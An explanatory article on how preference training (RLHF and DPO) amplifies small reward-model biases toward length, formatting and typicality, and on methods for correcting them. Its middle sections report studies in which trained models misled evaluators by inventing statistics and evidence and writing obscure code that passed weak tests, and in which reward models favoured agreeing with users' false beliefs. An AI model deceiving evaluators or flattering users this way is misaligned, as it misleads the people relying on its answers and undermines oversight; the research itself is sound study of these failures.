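Suppose a reward model scores answers with bullet points 0.2 higher than equally good answers in paragraphs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to people choosing the bullets only 55% of the time. A policy trained against this reward model can still end up using bullets in almost every answer, because bullets raise the score whenever they appear and the training objective rewards high scores rather than a match with that 55%.

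### From 20% of answers to 93%

The KL penalty limits this effect. For a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), so answers with higher rewards gain at the expense of the others.

If the starting model uses bullets in 20% of its answers, the odds of bullets are 20 to 80, or 0.25. When nothing else affects the reward, the ideal policy multiplies those odds by exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.1 the factor is 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.85 and the share of bulleted answers to 65%.

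| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Factor applied to the odds | Share of answers with bullets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of bullets by 55/45, the ratio by which people preferred them. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by that ratio raised to the tenth power, and at β = 0.05, to the twentieth.

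The effect of training also depends on how common a feature is at the start. With β = 0.1, a feature that starts in 1% of answers reaches only 7%, and one that the starting model never uses stays at zero. Training can change a habit most when the starting model already follows it some of the time.

These figures assume that bullets add exactly 0.2 to the score on every question and are unrelated to anything else that affects it. The share of bulleted answers will rise more than this if they also tend to be longer and the reward model favours length, and less if they tend to leave out explanations that the reward model favours.

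The figures also hold only if training reaches the ideal policy. Developers stop after a limited number of updates, and the model may be unable to represent that policy exactly. Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce answers that the model never writes during training. Some developers rescale the rewards during training, so a β of 0.1 can have different effects in two projects. The formula gives the direction and possible size of the effect, but it can't be used to predict what a particular model will do.

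### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

The share of answers with bullets can't exceed 100%, but answers can keep getting longer. In the tomato example, a reward model that could see only length learned to add 0.2 to the score for every 100 words, although the annotator's own weight was −0.2. Suppose the starting model's answers average 200 words and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. Under the ideal policy, the average rises by

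(standard deviation)² × weight / β

With lengths in hundreds of words and β = 0.1, this is 1 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, so the average answer doubles from 200 to 400 words. The average reward rises by 0.4, but if the extra words are padding, the annotator's own score for the answers falls by 0.4.

In reward overoptimization, training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality that the score should measure stops improving or gets worse. A small error may do little harm when the reward model only ranks existing answers, but training shifts the policy towards whichever answers benefit from the error. The policy can also start writing answers unlike any in the training data, for which the scores are less reliable.

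Lambert gives an example in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook. The developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models reported in 2023 that DPO improved results when people judged the answers but lowered benchmark scores.

### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. They grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token bands by length and compared the average rewards within each band. Gains within a band came from something other than length, and the rest came from the model's shift to longer answers.

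| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over the starting model | Win rate when trained on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Votes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Pairs made by a model | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

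WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, gave the most striking result and the only one based on paid human comparisons. People chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The 2% figure is rough because few answers after training were as short as those before it. When the team tripled the KL penalty, the lengths before and after training stayed closer together and the figure was 15%.

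In one experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. Models trained this way won about as often as those trained with a reward model. But AI models judged these comparisons instead of people, and they may favour longer answers, so the win rates don't show that people would like the answers equally well.

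Extra length alone doesn't explain the wins either. On WebGPT, answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to reach its target length by writing more descriptively.

Their experiments also give a rough test of the formula. If lengths follow a bell curve, tripling β should cut the added length to a third. It fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and it rose from 35 to 38 on RLCD. The formula may fit Stack badly because the answers there were already close to the maximum length, but that doesn't explain the RLCD result.

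### Longer answers after DPO

DPO, which has the same ideal policy as its target, can also lengthen answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on two datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

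After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything the annotators had judged. Answers also got longer as β got smaller, as the formula predicts. Park and colleagues link the problem to extrapolation, because DPO's implied rewards, like a separate reward model's, can be wrong for answers outside the training data.

This is the clearest evidence that training on human comparisons can turn a slight difference in length into a large one. It doesn't show whether people liked the longer answers, because GPT-4 judged the answers' quality.

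Lambert compares how Tülu 3, an open model, explained RLHF before and after preference training. The earlier version wrote four plain paragraphs. The later version gave similar information at roughly twice the length, with numbered points, bold labels and lists of applications and challenges. Tülu 3's developers had used a version of DPO that controls for length. One pair of answers can't show how typical this is, but it illustrates how length and formatting can increase together.

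Longer answers can still win human votes. Starling Beta, a model from March 2024, rose ten places on Arena after reinforcement learning, and its average answer got longer. But preference training doesn't have to make a model wordy. Lambert describes the Llama 3 models as more succinct and clever than others of their time, and says people generally credit their high Arena scores to that livelier personality.

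### Whether models are still getting longer

Recent measurements mostly show that answers have grown longer. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a study of how models' writing styles differ, found that word counts rose sharply in its 2026 models, while GPT-3.5 was among the terse ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the second figure may be a poor measure of the length of the answers people read.

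If people now ask harder questions, answers could be longer without being wordier. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, therefore used 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, such as a request for the capital of Australia. They counted how many characters each of 76 models added to the shortest sufficient answer. The typical excess was about ten times larger for the wordiest models than for the tersest. In an older comparison, *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), models in the GPT-3 family mostly wrote one to three times the length of the target answer, while the Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 families often wrote more than ten times its length.

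The differences remain in newer models. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of legal research, experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words and GPT-5.5 about 990, yet GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy of the models tested. Much of the extra length consisted of section headings, background and explanations of undisputed points. Accurate models tended to write more, but the paper attributes this to their general ability.

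Answers have lengthened overall, although some capable models are much terser than others. These measurements can't show how much of the growth comes from human choices, because the newer models also differ in size, example answers and standing instructions. Borisov and colleagues mention another possible cause, citing research that found models write more when uncertain and that their wordier answers are often less accurate.

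### Winning approval without being right more often

Reward overoptimization can also affect whether people notice mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, a model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 if they were correct and $1.50 if they were wrong. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

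The team compared models from before and after reinforcement learning. Approval means the share of answers that people accepted as correct:

| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong decisions by evaluators | Wrong answers accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
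| Programming | Two simple automatic tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. For a fair comparison, the last column includes only questions that both models got wrong. With the second reward model, evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues examined how the trained models had become more convincing. On the reading task, the models made up more plausible-sounding evidence, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. In one case, the model supported its choice with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of those tests and still fail the full set of tests.

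The Arena result is the most relevant to pairwise comparisons, because only that reward model learned from people choosing between two answers. The programming reward didn't come from people, although its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between students. When the team used actual correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

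The time limit probably made the effect larger. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models also had only about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Someone could repeat the study with a current model and vary the time limit.

### What happens to useful hedges

A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. If it gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Rewarding answers for sounding sure can weaken this relationship even if the model's factual knowledge stays the same.

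The model in the earlier example answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and hedges on 25, including 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. Of its 75 plain answers, 70 (93%) are right. We can treat its hedging as partly random, with a probability of 75% on each question it gets wrong and 12.5% on each it gets right. If a reward model turned HH-RLHF's 14-point gap against uncertain or deflecting answers into a penalty of 0.28 on every hedge, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of hedging by exp(−2.8), or about 0.06.

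The model would then hedge on only about 3 of its 20 wrong answers and 1 of its 80 right ones. A hedge would still be a useful warning, but only 82% of plain answers would be right. A reader who had learned to trust plain answers would get a wrong one about one time in six, up from one in fifteen.

This calculation shows how a small penalty on hedges could harm calibration, but it doesn't measure any actual model. It also treats deflections and honest hedges alike, though a better reward model might separate them. Wen and colleagues measured the confidence of the people judging the answers, not the model's calibration. After the model was trained with either reward model, evaluators on the reading task more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong argument was right. They warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities, because the payments discouraged people from saying they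 were unsure.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user with probability p. The ideal policy changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m_correct is the same average over its corrections. Agreement increases if m_agree is larger. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user or nearly always agrees, so a model that holds firmly to the right answer has little to lose from a biased reward.

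When the KL penalty is strong, training favours the kind of answer with the higher average reward. When it is weak, training can favour a kind with a lower average if a few of its answers get very high rewards. Suppose the user says that the fridge improves tomatoes, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 0.1. Most agreeing answers get 0, but one in twenty is charming and gets 0.6, so their average is only 0.03. With β = 1, agreement falls slightly, to 19%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 66%, because the policy has learned to write the charming answers much more often.

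Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. Training a model to maximise these scores would therefore still encourage it to agree with the user's mistake on those prompts.

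The team then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score, which is another way to optimise for reward. As they drew more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward models had favoured it and less common on the others. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in some tests and reduced it in others.

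These experiments show how training amplifies a bias that a reward model already has, but they don't show that human annotators caused the bias, because the researchers collected no new human choices. They suggest that annotators could contribute if they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may reward answers that share their misconceptions. The researchers expect such data to produce more sycophantic models than data with separate judges, but they didn't test this. It would be worth testing because annotators usually judged answers to their own prompts in the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied.

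### Fewer kinds of answer

A policy can also become repetitive when it keeps choosing the kinds of answer that score well, which researchers call mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chatbot that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and gives the same pun about being mugged each time.

The team argue that human preferences are an important cause, because annotators favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

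r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is, and the second term is higher for answers that the starting model was already likely to write. If α is positive, people favour typical answers among equally good ones. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

For equally good answers, training raises each starting probability to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already common. Suppose a model knows five equally funny jokes and tells them 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. After rescaling so the probabilities total 100%, the most common joke rises from 30% to 49% and the rarest falls from 10% to 2%.

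To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They found an α of 0.57 when they measured typicality with one large model and 0.65 with another. The team built the pairs from human ratings of single answers, so nobody had chosen between the two directly. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality, since the more typical one may be clearer.

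The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, an α of 0.57 for a joke of 20 tokens corresponds to only about 0.03 in the formula. With β = 0.1, the power would be about 1.3, and the most common joke would rise from 30% to 33%. On these figures, typicality bias would make the model somewhat more predictable but wouldn't make it tell the same joke every time.

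Other stages of training can also reduce variety. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that identified supervised fine-tuning as a major source of lost variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can therefore learn a stock plot from the examples it imitates, whatever annotators prefer.

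Fine-tuning can also make a model's output more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers varied more than the target data, and that training on examples could raise or lower variety to bring it closer to the target.

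## Ways to reduce these effects and what they cost

At any stage, developers can try to keep a small preference for length or layout from growing. They can change how annotators choose, edit the recorded choices, correct the reward model, penalise length while training the policy, or adjust the tests for comparing finished models. Changing how annotators choose takes up their time. Later changes are cheaper, but developers must decide how much of an answer's advantage came from its style rather than its content.

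### Asking annotators for more than a click

Clearer instructions take almost no extra work. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, tells annotators to penalise needless verbosity, but they can only do so if they recognise which words are needless.

Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues asked theirs whether the better answer was slightly better (m = 1), better (m = 2) or much better (m = 3). They tried two ways of adding this strength to the Bradley–Terry loss, where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers:

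margin loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(r_c − r_r)

The margin loss trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between two answers' scores when one answer is much better. The scaled loss counts a "much better" choice three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, the reward models trained with the ordinary loss and with the margin loss each scored 91.5, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

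Giving less weight to close calls might also reduce the influence of style, but this is conjecture, because the RewardBench total doesn't separate style from content. It might not help if annotators impressed by the layout call the neater answer "much better".

The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators also wrote down their reasons. A model trained to write an annotator's reason before giving a verdict scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0, so training on the reasons didn't produce a better judge. Developers can still read the reasons to learn what annotators think they are rewarding, although PRISM participants' reasons reflected their impressions of an answer more than its measurable features. Writing a reason might also make annotators read more carefully. This may have happened in Bharadwaj and colleagues' padding experiment, but that experiment had no comparison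 group.

Filtering out disagreements leaves less data. Wang and colleagues discarded about three in ten of their tasks because the annotators' verdicts either were far apart or averaged out to no preference.

Another option is to show annotators only pairs of answers that are similar in length, so that length can't decide the choice. But a reward model can't learn anything about length from such pairs. Adding long answers with few facts and short answers with many would solve that problem, but writing or finding these unusual answers makes the data more expensive.

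### Lawyers and the longer answer

Expert annotators might be less swayed by length. In MultiPref, experts favoured verbose answers slightly less than crowdworkers did. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed test with 51 practising lawyers, whose median experience was ten years. It examined whether lawyers judge legal work better by comparing two answers or by scoring each one with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or deduct points.

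The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "intermediate", "good" and "excellent" answers to each. The instructions for each level asked for different degrees of six qualities, such as precision, completeness and willingness to take a position, so the intended order didn't depend on either method of judging. The levels overlapped, since GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one only 69 times out of 100.

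For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers, one from each level, against a rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods and produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

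Comparisons recovered the intended order far better, in less than half the time. The first row looks much more impressive than the second because it pools many lawyers' judgments. Lawyers compared each pair of levels in each task 17 times on average. If each lawyer independently favours the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time.

The rubrics may have done badly because they measured things other than the six qualities the team varied. When the team compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The team cautions that other rubrics might do better. The study raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear, and its tasks covered only some areas of American legal practice.

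Length is a bigger complication, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order better than the lawyers' choices did.

The team therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again after switching which answer was longer. The team kept the excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the intermediate one to exceed it by about the original difference in length. For example, a 1,000-word intermediate answer paired with a 2,000-word excellent answer became about 3,000 words long. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

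To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the team split it into a length part L and a remainder Q, and assumed that the switch reversed L and left Q unchanged:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length was associated with about 66% of the excellent answers' 20.3-point advantage. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

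Yang and colleagues stress that this does not measure length bias. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, so a lawyer may be right to prefer it. The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers in other ways, and the benefit of being longer may not equal the penalty for being shorter.

Under the same assumptions, the excellent answers would win 57.0% of the time if the two answers were equally long. That is close to the 54.2% the lawyers achieved with rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Much of the apparent advantage of comparisons could therefore come from length. The team acknowledge that comparisons may also have been faster partly because lawyers took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer.

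Expert judgments are also expensive. The team value the lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment, though many of the hours were unpaid. De Langis and colleagues paid crowdworkers less than 30 cents a pair. A comparison also doesn't record which criterion an answer failed, so a developer who needs that information will still want a rubric.

### Editing the recorded choices

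Developers can also edit the data they already have. Arena visitors usually vote against refusals, even when the other answer is unsafe. Movva and colleagues took the pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. They trained one small Llama reward model on the original votes and another on the edited votes, then tested both on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The edits raised accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the test, which includes maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

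So a developer can reverse a strong tendency by editing a small number of votes, at least when they know which pairs to edit and which answer should have won. For unsafe requests, the developer's safety policy determines which answer should have won. The edited reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment didn't train a chatbot on the edited votes, so it doesn't show whether one would also refuse harmless requests.

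The relabelling experiment didn't cover style, and style preferences would be harder to correct this way. Suppose answers with lists win 650 of 1,000 pairs. Swapping the result in 150 of those wins would leave 500 wins and 500 losses, so the reward model would no longer be trained to favour lists overall. But nobody knows which 150 answers won because of the list. If the developer picks them at random, many will be answers that deserved to win, and swapping those results will train the reward model to score better advice lower. There would also be more votes to sort through, because markdown differed between the two answers in 45% of Arena pairs, compared with 16% for refusals.

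### Rewriting answers to the same length

A developer can test whether a reward model's choice depended on length by changing an answer's length and checking whether the choice changes. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use GPT-4o mini to rewrite A at B's length without changing its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B to the shortened A, its original preference probably depended on the extra words.

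The team sampled 50,000 pairs from RLHFlow in which the preferred answer was the longer one, and made several rewrites for each pair. They called a pair biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the reward model's preference, and 47% of the pairs met this test. For the biased pairs, they created new training examples in which the originally rejected answer beats a shortened version of the preferred one. They also added pairs of equal length in which one answer had lost details or contained wrong information, so that the reward model would learn to judge content. This produced about 412,000 training examples.

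The labels for the shortened answers came from a reward model's preferences, not from people, because the team had discarded the original choices. The method therefore assumes that the reward model judges content well once the lengths are equal. The percentages below show how often the reward model picked the better answer before and after the team retrained it on these examples:

| Test | Before | After |
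|---|---|---|
| Arena pairs in which people chose a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench, average of all four categories | 48.6% | 50.6% |

The retrained model no longer favoured the longer answer, but its accuracy on chat fell from fairly high to slightly below 50%, the score expected from guessing on each of these tests. Length may have been a useful clue to which chat answer was better, and the retrained model doesn't seem to have learned another.

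The policy trained with this reward model did better than those figures suggest. Its answers were 45% shorter on average than those of a policy trained with the original reward model, and its win rate against Llama 2 7B was 32.6%, up from 28.5%. It's hard to explain why such a weak reward model trained a better policy. Its average scores may hide improvements on the kinds of answer this policy wrote, or the original reward model's preference for length may have harmed training more than the rest of what it had learned helped. The models had only 3 billion parameters, so a test with stronger ones would be useful.

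### Subtracting the average reward for length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They take a set of answers that the reward model has already scored and draw a smooth curve through the average score at each length. The difference between two points on the curve is their estimate of the length bias, which they subtract from the gap between two answers:

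corrected gap = r_A − r_B − [average reward at A's length − average reward at B's length]

If 400-word answers usually score 0.4 higher than 200-word answers, correcting for length means that a 400-word answer has to score more than 0.4 higher than a 200-word one to rank above it. A single processor can correct 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds.

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised RewardBench scores by an average of up to 3.1 points, depending on the version of the method. The typical correlation between length and reward, ignoring its direction, fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The method also works for Markdown formatting, where calibrating on the number of headings, lists and bold passages instead of characters raised scores by about 1.9 points.

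*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a related idea during training. A small extra model learns how reward varies with length, even if the relationship isn't linear, and the developers use that relationship to correct the reward model.

Calibration assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, which isn't true in the tomato example. The annotator there adds 0.5 for each useful fact and subtracts 0.2 for every 100 words. Suppose a reward model reproduces her scores exactly. It scores the longer answer in her pairs 0.4 higher on average, because that answer usually has more useful facts. Calibration subtracts this 0.4 as if it were bias.

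Now she compares two new answers, the longer of which has one more useful fact and 200 more words. She scores the longer answer 0.1 higher (0.5 − 0.4), but the calibrated reward model scores it 0.3 lower, so calibration has made a perfect reward model worse. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias, but the developer has to decide how much to subtract.

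### Making length depend on the request

A reward model that ignores length completely will misjudge answers to a request for at most 50 words. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, try to teach the reward model when length matters.

To test how much ordinary reward models rely on the question, they first replaced every question with the words "empty prompt". The models still preferred the same answer in at least 88% of pairs, and their accuracy hardly changed. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the pairs, so always picking the longer one would have been about as accurate as most of these models. The team see this, along with a strong correlation between scores and length, as evidence of length bias.

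The test with empty prompts is weaker evidence than the correlation, because a good answer often looks good without its question. Movva and colleagues found that including the question didn't improve their predictions of human choices, perhaps because the answers usually reveal the question. But these reward models performed at about chance when the question set a word limit and only one answer met it, so they had not learned to use length when the question called for it.

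To teach them, Cai and colleagues keep the answer the same and change the question. They add a length limit that the chosen answer y_c breaks, giving the question x_broken, and another that the rejected answer y_r meets, giving x_met. Training then lowers

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x_broken, y_c)) − λ · log σ(r(x_met, y_r) − r(x, y_r))

where λ sets the weight of the second part. For example, if the chosen answer about tomatoes has 200 words, it should score higher for "Do tomatoes belong in the fridge?" than for the same question with a limit of 100 words. A general bonus for long answers can't help the reward model here, because both scores are for the same answer and the bonus cancels out. The reward model has to compare the length of the answer with the request.

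Cai and colleagues report that this improved both the reward models' judgments of quality and their ability to follow length limits. The improvement in quality judgments needs separate testing, because a reward model could satisfy this loss just by checking length limits. Any bonus for good content also cancels out if the bonus doesn't depend on the question.

The method helps most when users say how long an answer should be. Most people who ask about tomatoes don't specify a length, so the reward model still has to infer from the question whether they want one line or four paragraphs.

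### Penalising length during DPO

Park and colleagues, who found that DPO roughly doubled the length of answers, also proposed a way to limit it. They subtract a penalty α for each unit of length from the reward, so the policy should maximise

average of r(x, y) − α · |y| − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where |y| is the length of the answer. Solving for the reward as in ordinary DPO adds one term to the loss:

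loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] + α · (|y_c| − |y_r|))

If the chosen answer is longer, the extra term is positive and already accounts for part of the choice, so training raises that answer's probability less than ordinary DPO would. If the chosen answer is shorter, the term is negative and training raises its probability more. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO.

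The right α is hard to find because training enlarges mistakes in the penalty just as it enlarges a bias. In the earlier calculation, a reward model that added 0.2 for every 100 words doubled the ideal policy's average answer from 200 words to 400. A penalty of 0.2 per 100 words would keep the average at 200. If a developer overestimated the bias by 50% and set the penalty at 0.3, the average would fall to 100.

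Huang and colleagues compared a fixed penalty with calibration in a related experiment. For each prompt, a reward model scored five answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair for DPO. The team chose the pairs using uncorrected rewards, rewards with a fixed penalty for each character, or calibrated rewards. The win rates in this table are length-controlled, meaning that they include an adjustment for the length of the answers:

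| Training | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: average characters | Gemma 2 9B: win rate | Gemma 2 9B: average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Uncorrected rewards | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| Fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Calibrated rewards | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

Both corrections prevented most or all of the growth in length and raised the win rate. They also reduced a side effect of DPO, which lowered Gemma's average score on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning from 63.7 to 58.9 with uncorrected rewards, but only to 60.8 with calibrated ones. But an AI judge decided the win rates, so they don't show whether people would prefer the shorter answers.

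### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The adjustment in that table comes from length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the original AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 prompts and can raise its win rate against a fixed opponent by writing more. The newer version fits a regression to GPT-4's verdicts:

P(model beats opponent) = σ(model term + length term + prompt term)

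The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and the prompt term allows for some prompts being harder for a particular model. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Style control makes a similar adjustment to Arena's human votes.

Huang and colleagues used answers from five models told to be concise, to be verbose or to answer normally to test how easily a model could exploit each version. A measure of how much the win rate varied with these instructions fell from about 28% for the original AlpacaEval to 11% for the length-controlled one. The length-controlled ranking also agreed better with human votes. Its rank correlation with an early version of the Arena ranking was 0.975, against 0.927 for the original. With a later version that covered more models, the improvement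 was smaller, from 0.944 to 0.953.

The adjustment can also hide a loss of content. A model that becomes so brief that it leaves out useful facts will lose more comparisons, but the regression may attribute some of these losses to length and raise the adjusted win rate to compensate. Developers who use length-controlled scores to choose a length penalty may therefore choose one that is too strong. Reporting the ordinary win rate as well makes this mistake easier to notice.

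### When a correction goes too far

There is some evidence that correcting for verbosity can make answers too short or make a reward model worse. Huang and colleagues applied the same fixed penalty to several reward models and used each one to rank 184 language models. For InternLM2 7B, one of the less length-biased reward models, the correlation between its ranking and Arena's fell from 0.905 to 0.641. For Eurus 7B, the most biased, the penalty made no difference. Reward models use different scales, so a penalty that has no effect on one can be too large for another. They also note that, on RewardBench, the penalty made some reward models prefer shorter answers.

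Policies can also overcorrect for length. In the DPO experiment, the fixed penalty left Gemma's answers slightly shorter than before training. With a second reward model, they were about 6% shorter, at 1,426 characters, and won 66.3% of the time. Calibrated rewards led to answers of 1,780 characters that won 70.5% of the time. The penalty may have removed something useful, though the two policies differed in more than length.

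Kim and colleagues found a larger drop when they tested ODIN, an earlier method that trains a reward model to score length and quality separately so that the length score can be ignored. Training a model with ODIN roughly halved the length of its answers. Its ordinary win rate fell from 25.7% to 11.3%, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 17.0% to 12.2%. The team rebuilt ODIN on their own small model, so the original might do better. But the result shows that shorter answers can be much worse even after an adjustment for length.

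### Useful length and useful warmth

Critics of these corrections argue that length and warmth are often part of what makes an answer good, and for length the evidence supports them. The lawyers may have preferred longer answers partly because the analysis was better, and Kim and colleagues' reward model became much less accurate on chat when it stopped favouring length. Even careful calibration can move a reward model away from what people choose. After Huang and colleagues calibrated one model, its correlation with Arena's ordinary ranking fell from 0.868 to 0.822, while its correlation with Arena's length-adjusted ranking rose from 0.843 to 0.868. Whether the calibration improved that model depends on which ranking better reflects what people want.

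This is a reason to let the correction vary with the question, as the weight on length did in Bu and colleagues' reward model. Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred scored answers are enough to estimate the calibration curve, so a developer could fit one curve for recipes and another for questions about dates. A long recipe would then lose credit only for being longer than recipes with similar scores usually are. These experiments didn't test separate curves. Fitting them wouldn't solve the whole problem, because longer recipes may still be better on average than shorter ones.

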